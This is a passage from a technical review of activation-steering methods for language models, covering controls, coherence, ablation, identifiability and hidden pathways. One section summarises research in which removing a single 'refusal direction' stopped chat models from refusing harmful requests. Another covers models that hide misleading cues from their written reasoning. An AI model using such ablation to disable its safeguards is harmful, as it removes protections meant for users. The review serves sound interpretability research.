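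The choice of layer can go wrong if researchers compare layers on the test items or rely on probe scores. Both problems occurred in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put misleading cues into multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, and steered three models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. They used the layer whose probe best predicted whether the model would mention the cue, and they measured the probes on the test items, which they acknowledge makes the scores optimistic. Probe scores are also a poor guide to where steering works. The truthfulness study found this with Llama's layers, and in the cue study steering worked no better for cues with better probes.

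They added the vector at every generated token, which is a common choice. Adding it only at the last prompt token is a weaker intervention, but it tests more specifically whether changing the model's state just before it starts writing is enough to change the response.

Testing a range of positive and negative strengths helps to separate the trait from general disruption. If the direction carries the trait, one sign should raise the trait score and the other should lower it, whereas disruption may change the score in the same way under both signs. Suppose the average trait score is 40 without steering, 60 at a strength of 2 and 50 at a strength of −2. The changes are +20 and +10, so steering raises the score by 15 points on average, and the sign shifts it only 5 points above or below that average.

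Braun used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarised the results with the slope of the best-fitting line. Because these strengths are symmetric around zero, any change that is the same at positive and negative strengths cancels out of the slope. The full curve is still worth publishing, since steering can't reduce a trait that the model never shows, and that alone will make the curve lopsided.

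### Text that breaks under steering

As the steering strength rises, the model eventually repeats itself or produces nonsense, and such text can pass a test for the trait. A keyword check for refusals will count "I cannot" repeated fifty times as a refusal. If the aim is to *reduce* toxicity or flattery, gibberish scores perfectly because it contains neither. A judge model that rates only kindness may give a high score to a string of kind words. Measures based on the probability of the next token don't use the generated text. Repetitive text accounted for one false success in the study of conflicting instructions.

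The remedy is to score coherence separately from the concept and require both to be high. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, steered four models towards 50 concepts and had a judge rate each response for the concept and for fluency. They combined the two ratings with the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A response that scores 0.9 for the concept and 0.1 for fluency gets 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

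Discarding incoherent responses inflates the success rate. If steering makes 60 of 100 responses incoherent and 30 of the other 40 show the trait, the success rate is 75% among coherent responses but 30% overall. A study should report both the overall rate and the share of responses that were incoherent.

One can find the coherent range by setting a minimum average fluency and taking the largest strength that stays above it. But some damage appears while the text still reads well. Sun and Zhang saw their model give less varied answers, switch between English and Chinese, and make choices that didn't match its stated reasoning. A judge that checks only grammar would miss that mismatch. Sun and Zhang tested strengths from -5 to 5 and did most of their analysis between -3 and 3.

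It also helps to count changes in both directions. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues compared each steered response with the unsteered response to the same question. Their main result was the number of responses that gained a mention of the cue minus the number that lost one. In several settings, steering added a mention to many responses but removed it from about as many. Looking only at responses that initially lacked a mention would have made steering seem successful, even though the total number with a mention barely changed.

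### Random controls and prompting

A random control repeats the intervention with a random direction. If the random direction changes the trait score as much as the trait direction does, the effect isn't specific to the trait direction.

Most random controls have the same length as the trait direction, which makes them too easy to beat. Shafran and Geva measured how strongly a small push of fixed length moves a model's output scores, regardless of which words benefit. This sensitivity was 90% higher for mean differences than for random directions. The KL divergence grows with the square of this sensitivity, so a mean difference would cause roughly 3.6 times as much divergence as a random direction of the same length. A fairer control strengthens the random push until both pushes cause the same KL divergence on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker matched KL divergence in this way when they compared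 probes with mean differences.

One random direction isn't enough as a control, because its effect could be unusually small or large. With 19 random directions, a trait direction that is no different from them still has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. If the researcher chose the trait direction's layer by its steering effect, they should choose each random direction's layer the same way.

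Comparing directions for related traits is a harder test than comparing against random directions. Sun and Zhang extracted one direction for the model's own altruism and another for expecting altruism from other players. When they asked the model to predict what another player would give, the expectation direction moved its predictions more than the altruism direction did. This suggests the directions are at least partly specific, which a comparison with random directions could not have shown.

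Comparing steering with prompting shows whether steering is useful in practice. An instruction to be generous takes a minute to write, and it also made the model in the games more generous. If an instruction produces the same trait score with more coherent text, there is little practical reason to steer, although the steering result is still evidence about cause. A fair comparison tunes the wording of the instruction on the same prompts as the steering strength. Otherwise, it compares the best of many steering settings with a single untuned instruction.

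### Adding and removing the direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a trait, so the prompts must be ones on which the model doesn't normally show that trait. Removal tests whether the direction is necessary, so the model must already show the trait before the direction is removed.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), reports the classic experiment that both removes and adds a direction. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and several token positions near the end of the prompt. They then used validation prompts to pick one direction that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.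 In the tests, removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Refusal suits this pair of tests because prompts that cause it and prompts that don't are both easy to find. Malice is much harder to test because an ordinary assistant almost never shows it, so the removal test would have almost no malice to eliminate.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position. Removing it at a single layer can fail because later layers also add to the residual stream and can restore the component.

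Steering with a negative strength can't replace removal, because it shifts every projection by the same amount instead of setting each one to zero. If two activations have projections of 2.6 and 5, a strength of −2.6 changes them to 0 and 2.4, while removal changes both to 0. However, zero is not always a neutral value. If activations without the trait have an average projection of 5, removal pushes activations outside their natural range, and the trait may disappear because of that damage.

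Experiments that remove a direction also need a better control than removing a random one. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A more informative control is to remove a direction for some other trait, along which activations vary about as much as they do along the direction being tested.

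### Why one push works on some prompts and reverses on others

Shafran and Geva explain this variation by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. Take a concept such as refusal, and the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't". Let $r_i$ be 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token $i$. The concept's total probability is

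$$P = \sum_i r_i p_i$$

The softmax function converts the logits, the model's raw scores, into probabilities. Let $J$ be the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to the activation. A small push $v$ then changes the logits by about $\Delta z = Jv$, and the probabilities by

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

The sum on the right is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by *more than average*. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

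$$\Delta P \approx \sum_i p_i\, r_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv)$$

which is the covariance between belonging to the concept and gaining in logit. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

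Capacity is the general sensitivity that makes equal-length random controls too weak. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ because $r$ contains only zeros and ones, so it is 0.5 when the concept's probability is 50% and about 0.1 when that probability is 1% or 99%. It doesn't depend on the push. Alignment measures whether the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

Alignment can be negative even if the push raises the concept's logit. Suppose the model is choosing between three tokens, with the same probabilities on two prompts, but the same push changes the logits differently:

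| Token | Probability | Logit change, prompt A | Logit change, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "sure" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

On prompt A, the average logit change is 0.11, so the probability of "cannot" rises by about $0.2 \times (0.3 - 0.11) = 0.038$. On prompt B, the average is 0.17 and the probability falls by 0.014. Steering towards refusal made refusal less likely on prompt B because it raised the logit of "sure" more than that of "cannot". The alignment is 0.91 on prompt A and −0.26 on prompt B. Real models can behave like this because their later layers are not linear, so $J$ depends on the activation and therefore on the prompt.

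The formula covers one output token, but a push can also affect later ones. Shafran and Geva extend the formula by adding up the same calculation over the following positions.

### Testing the three factors

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each from a different model family. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 neutral sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once normally and once for each concept. The researchers counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's training completions but never in the normal ones. This definition is loose because it includes words that appeared only by chance.

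They then steered on 16,000 passages of web text, using each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight positions. They measured the actual change in the concept's probability at the end of the passage and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low, and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept.

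The formula implies that a low factor weakens the effect, at least for small pushes. The experiment shows that the factors vary enough between ordinary passages to determine whether steering works. The exact percentages depend on comparing the top and bottom quarters of cases, and comparing halves instead would probably give smaller percentages.

Alignment is the hardest factor for a fixed vector to achieve. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept on each prompt. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept on two prompts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction from one prompt kept at most 40% of its alignment on another, and less than 10% in early layers.

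The position of the push matters for the same reason. In one example, the researchers pushed towards green on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Alignment was only 0.14 at the last token but 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier, where the predicted effect on the final answer was 3.2 times as large.

Responsiveness limits what steering can do without damaging the text. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already in the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions showed the same pattern. For Llama, that 2.5% still includes more than 3,000 tokens, but the result suggests that steering mostly shifts probability among continuations that the prompt already allows.

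The cue study also found that the prompts matter more than the source of the vector. In Gemma-3-12B, steering raised mentions of the Stanford professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A vector extracted from one dataset often worked about as well on another dataset as that dataset's own vector. In the two smaller models, steering had little or no consistent effect. The study didn't measure the three factors, so its results don't show which of them was responsible.

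### Restricting a probe to influential directions

Capacity may also help in training probes that steer better. Shafran and Geva averaged each model's sensitivity over many examples of a concept and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained a logistic probe as usual, but after every training step they deleted any part of the probe outside those directions.

For the steering test, they generated text from 16 neutral openings at 14 steering strengths. They chose the strength by cross-validation, dividing the openings into five groups, picking the best strength on four and measuring the result on the fifth, until each group had been the test group once. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 17% for Llama, 23% for Mistral, 57% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

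Much of what an ordinary probe uses for detection therefore has little influence on the output. However, the restricted probes often did only about as well as mean differences, which take much less computation. Restricted probes are most useful when one direction has to both detect and steer.

### Predicting which traits will steer

A full sweep takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict from the training examples whether steering will work. Braun tested how well the examples agree with each other. His 36 datasets contain questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. For each question, he subtracted the activation at the patient answer from the activation at the impatient one, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. He then measured the cosine between each difference and the steering vector.

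In datasets where the differences pointed in more similar directions, steering had larger effects on new questions and moved the model's preference in the wrong direction less often. In the least steerable datasets, some differences were at right angles to the vector. It makes sense that one vector can't work well for all questions if their differences point in different directions.

But part of the correlation with effect size may arise because higher agreement makes the steering vector longer. If all the differences have the same length $L$ and their average cosine with the vector is $c$, the vector has length $cL$. Braun steered with multiples of this raw vector, so at the same multiplier, a behaviour with an agreement of 0.6 gets a push three times as long as one with an agreement of 0.2. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because for small pushes it depends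 only on the sign of the effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested class separation, meaning how far apart the two groups of activations are compared with the spread inside each:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the mean difference, and the denominator is the sum of the variances of all coordinates in both groups. Across 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, measured by the same kind of slope Braun used. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement between differences correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

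They also created artificial activations with a known true direction. The closer the mean difference was to that direction, the higher the ratio tended to be (rank correlation 0.91). So the ratio may predict steerability because well-separated examples give a more accurate vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their evidence is correlational. They didn't change the separation to see whether steerability changed too, and a third property could cause both. That property could be the vector's length, which appears in the numerator of the separation measure and may also determine how strongly each multiplier steers the model. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, so neither shows that separation predicts good steering in free text, where steering that strongly changes the answer might also damage the writing.

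These results are compatible with the finding that the direction that best detects a trait may steer badly. That finding comes from comparing different directions for one trait, while these studies compare many traits, using a mean difference for each. There are exceptions, such as Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which separated the two groups poorly but still steered well.

### An audit of 53 traits

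Zeng and colleagues tested which of 53 traits a persona vector can change. They had a judge rate each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and at five positive strengths, then sorted the traits into three groups. A *natural* trait scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points at the highest strength. A *steerable* trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. An *intractable* trait either started below 70 and gained less than 10, or gave no usable vector.

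| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

(One generic trait is missing for gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write any examples of "evil".)

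Both models already showed all nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. Exaggerated or undesirable styles gained the most, with hyperbole first in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six natural ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering amplifies departures from a model's defaults but barely changes the defaults.

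The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but a ceiling effect may explain the second. A trait that scores 92 out of 100 without steering can gain at most 8 points, so no vector could make it count as steerable. Testing whether the vector controls such a trait requires steering with a negative strength. If that lowered the score from 92 to 40, the vector would clearly affect the trait. The audit has no systematic sweep of negative strengths, as its authors acknowledge.

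The labels depend mostly on how the model handles each trait before steering. Zeng and colleagues tested a quick screen that needs no steering. It labels a trait natural if it scores at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. Its labels matched those from the full sweep for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. They recommend the screen as a way to save computation, but the match also means the steering results rarely changed a label.

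Averaging can also hide an effect, because the audit averages each trait's gain over the layers it tested, usually five. A vector that adds 40 points at one layer and nothing at the other four has an average gain of 8, so the audit would class the trait as intractable if it started below 70. The audit has no random controls, so some of the gains could come from disruption. In addition, gpt-oss judged its own responses. The categories are a reasonable guide to which traits to study first, but an "intractable" label doesn't prove that a model lacks a direction for the trait.

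### Changing choices as well as wording

Most of these experiments measure what the model writes about a trait or which answer it prefers. Sun and Zhang used games, which also show whether steering changed the model's decisions.

Steering towards altruism changed both the model's choices and the reasons it gave. The model shared more in all three games where the researchers compared amounts, and it cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The change in its reasons showed in the Dictator Game, where the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a steering strength of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" never appeared at −3 and appeared 1.1 times per response at 3.

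The forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings in every game, but the model's choices often didn't become more forgiving. The model sent less money in the trust games and made less forgiving choices in games about paying to punish someone and choosing a partner. Someone who relied only on the judge's ratings would have concluded that the vector worked in every game.

Sometimes steering is meant to change only the wording of a response. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues wanted their models to admit to using a cue without relying on it more. In Gemma-3-12B on MMLU, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%, while the share that chose the cued answer rose only from 32% to 35%. Among responses that chose the cued answer, the share that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

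## Deciding what a successful steering result shows about the model

A steering experiment that passes the controls in the previous section is good evidence that moving the activation along the direction can change the behaviour. The model may still not use the direction when nobody intervenes, because steering can succeed for other reasons:

- The push may move several variables at once, and the wrong one may produce the effect.
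- Many other directions may have the same effect, so the result doesn't single this one out.
- The push may create activations that never occur naturally and engage a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

### Pushes that move several variables

If the sycophantic responses used to compute a mean difference are also warmer, steering will increase both agreement and warmth. A judge that scores warmth as sycophancy will then count the steering as a success even if the model endorses no more false claims than before.

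In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give an example in which both variables are easy to measure. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers then computed the mean difference between final-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and lists with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100.

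If this vector carries only the mean, adding half of it to the activations for 300 should give predictions centred on 500 with the same spread. The predictions moved to 500, but they also became much more spread out. Measuring only the average prediction would not have revealed the change in spread.

Nobody has a full list of the variables that might change when researchers steer a character trait. Researchers can still score the likely ones separately, such as warmth, length and agreement with false claims. They can also extract a direction for warmth, remove that component from the sycophancy direction and steer again. If the model still endorses more false claims, warmth wasn't responsible. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed component may have carried some of the sycophancy too.

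### Whether many directions have the same effect

A quantity is identifiable if observations could in principle determine its value. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that steering vectors are not identifiable from a model's behaviour.

Their argument uses the matrix $J$ of the logits' sensitivities to the activation, which also appeared in the three-factor decomposition. For a small push, the logits change by about $\alpha J v$. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

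$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. The vectors that $J$ sends to zero form its null space. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the later layers respond only to the component along $(0.8, -0.6)$, so $(0.6, 0.8)$ is in the null space. Adding three times that vector to $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives $(2.6, 1.8)$, which steers in exactly the same way, although the cosine between the two steering vectors is only 0.32.

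Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They scored the responses with automatic classifiers and measured differences with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treated results as equivalent when $d$ was below 0.2.

In their main test, they added a random unit vector $v_\perp$, at right angles to $v$, and compared steering with $v + v_\perp$ to steering with $v$ on 100 prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In another test, they compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. The cosines between these two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.25 in size. (Two of the ten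 comparisons were above the threshold of 0.2.)

The proof has a gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for *every* prompt and strength, but $J$ changes with the prompt. Their detailed proof takes $v_0$ from the null space of $J$ and then sets $J(x)v_0$ to zero for all prompts $x$, which is valid only if $v_0$ is in every prompt's null space. Even large null spaces may not share a direction. In two dimensions, for example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second for another, each prompt has a null direction, but they share none.

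$J$ also may not have a null space at all, since a model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on measurements suggesting that only 57 to 139 dimensions matter. But those measurements describe how activations vary across 200 prompts, and the covariance of 200 activations can't have a rank above 199, whatever the later layers do with them. They concede that they haven't verified that the directions in which activations barely vary are the ones the later layers ignore. The two sets of directions can be very different, because pushing activations along a direction in which they never vary naturally may have a large effect.

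The main test also can't distinguish their view from its opposite. Suppose there were only one formality direction, so that formality depended only on the component along $v$. Since $v_\perp$ adds nothing along $v$, steering with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$ would still produce equally formal text, and $d$ would be small.

The paper's own logit measurements show that the added vector, $v_\perp$, is not in the null space. If it were, adding it would barely move the logits. With $v_\perp$ scaled to the same length as $v$, adding it moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as $v$ did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The two steering vectors may give similar trait scores, but they don't give the same outputs.

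Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did, and the ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73. The ratio is below 1 because only the first change keeps $v$. For formality in Llama, $v$ moved the logits by 119 and $v_\perp$ by 64. If random vectors have about the same effect as $v_\perp$, and the shifts are roughly at right angles, replacing $v$ should move the logits by about $\sqrt{119^2 + 64^2} = 135$. The measured value was 137.

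The test with principal components avoids the problem of the perturbed vector containing the original. But its result doesn't show that either vector changed the trait, since two vectors with no effect would also be equivalent. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the researchers chose each sign by its effect on the trait, about half of the components should have steered the wrong way and differed greatly in effect from the mean difference. None differed that much, which suggests that the effects on the classifier scores were weak.

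Venkatesh and Kurapath say their vectors reliably shift behaviour as intended, and they plot scores from strength 0 (no steering) upwards. But the effect sizes behind their claim of equivalence all compare one steered condition with another. When they varied the prompts, the effect size $d$ between steering with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noise should generally make $d$ smaller, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

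A weaker version of their conclusion still holds. A trait score is one number and an activation has thousands of coordinates, so many different small steering vectors must change the score on a given prompt by the same amount. Measuring more outputs on more prompts rules out more of these vectors. To show that steering vectors remain ambiguous even then, a study would need vectors that have low cosine similarity to each other, each outperform no steering and random controls, and have matching effects across a wide range of outputs.

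### Activations that never occur naturally

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often interventions produce unnatural activations. They begin with value swapping, also called activation patching, which replaces part of the activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input.

Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two of them, $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$, lie on the edge. Replacing the first coordinate of the second activation with that of the first gives $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$, so it lies outside the disc, even though each coordinate came from a real input. Grant and colleagues prove that the same happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Steering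 moves activations out of the disc even more easily, because adding a vector to an activation on the edge can push it straight out.

They then measured three methods in real models:

- adding a mean difference;
- rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a combination of learned features;
- Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the activation space to find parts whose values can be swapped to change the behaviour in a chosen way.

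In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues measured this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

They don't regard all divergence as a problem. If the next computation multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, a change $u$ with $Wu = 0$ doesn't affect the result, so they call it harmless, at least for claims about the computation as a whole. They call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive for natural activations and affects the output only because of the intervention.

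They construct an example of a hidden pathway with a mean difference. Activations have four coordinates and feed three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the total is positive. There are two natural activations for class A and two for class B, and the mean difference is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the B activations gives the last two rows:

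| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works every time. But B1 becomes an A only because of $u_3$, which is silent for every natural activation, so this success reveals nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. (Grant and colleagues attribute the effect of the push in general to $u_3$, although B2 changes through $u_1$, which A1 also uses.)

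Hidden pathways can also make an intervention look safe when it isn't. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", whose score depends on $u_3$ and on a signal from the context. With steering, the answer for B1 switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, compared with 1.25 without steering. A researcher who tested only prompts with a weak signal would miss this side effect.

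They propose an extra penalty for methods such as DAS that learn which directions to swap. If a swap should produce an activation that means "Tuesday, morning", they average natural activations with that meaning and penalise the altered activation's distance and angle from the average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a small synthetic task, training only on a version of the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes the method hadn't seen.

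Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural. In the table, the average of A1 and A2 is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, for which all three units are zero, so the network doesn't classify it as an A. A plain mean difference also involves no training, so there is nowhere to add a penalty. For mean differences, the paper's other advice is more useful, which is to report how far steering moves activations from the natural ones and to test it in many contexts.

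### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a hidden pathway that can mislead value swapping along a single direction. For a unit-length direction $v$, the swap gives the target activation the source's projection:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}})\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

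Here is what happens when we swap a value from the input 5 into the input 1. The last row is not in the paper.

| Direction (before scaling to length 1) | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the coordinate that carries $x$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0), disconnected plus dormant | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1), the mean difference | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The first two directions are at right angles and have exactly the same effect. The inputs differ in the disconnected coordinate, and swapping along $(1, 1, 0)$ transfers part of that difference to the dormant coordinate, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the direction appears to carry $x$, although the network never uses it that way. The activation $(1, 0, 5)$ is also unnatural, but this is harmless because the first coordinate doesn't affect the output.

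They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right completion is the name that hasn't been repeated, here "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which position the repeated name had, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which had seemed to contribute almost nothing, and another in the residual stream. They then swapped values between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

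| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

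A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, yet swapping along one direction within it nearly halved the preference for the right name. Removing that direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. The effect of the residual-stream direction hardly depended on its disconnected part.

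Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but consider them facts about the geometry of activations, not illusions. They also argue that the test would reject directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the copying network, they split $(0, 0, 1)$ into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping the activation for input 5 into the run on input 1 along the remainder gives only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the coordinate that carries $x$ is illusory.

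This calculation depends on leaving the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ at its original length. The swapping formula requires unit length, and with it the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it removes their counterexample. Rescaling also exposes a different flaw, which is that the illusory direction passes the test too, because the connected part of $(1, 1, 0)$ points the same way as $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The test can't distinguish the two directions here because the network has only one output. In GPT-2, the MLP writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so the test is more informative.

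Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction does anything worth explaining, since swapping along it changed only 4.2% of answers. They reproduced this figure and got 70% for the residual stream. They point out that a 50% fall in the preference could be trivial, such as a probability change from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average preference for the right name was about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the underlying logit difference would reduce this to about 6 to 1, which is a real change even though GPT-2 would still prefer the right name.

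Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, where they trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues' objection to this experiment is stronger, because a direction that has to work on only one pair may just force one answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The label matters little for deciding what the model ordinarily uses. If a direction has its effect through a component that is dormant on natural inputs, swapping activations along it shows what the network can do but not how it normally produces the behaviour.

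Steering with mean differences is less prone to this problem than training a direction to have the largest possible effect. A dormant component is about the same with and without the trait, so it largely cancels out of a mean difference, as in the last row of the copying example. Training does not cancel it, and in that network the vector with the largest effect for its length is proportional to $(0, 2, 1)$, which is mostly dormant. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where most steering is done. But the example from Grant and colleagues shows that a mean difference can still activate a hidden pathway.

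### Steering along curved paths

If natural activations lie along a curve, steering in a straight line will move them off it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered along the curve instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. They drew a smooth curve through these averages and replaced the model's activation with successive points along it.

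The curved path from one day to another moved the model's answer through the days in between. With a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words that weren't days sometimes became more likely than any single day. The geometry explains this, because if the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others.

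To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities and added up how far each path's outputs strayed from it:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

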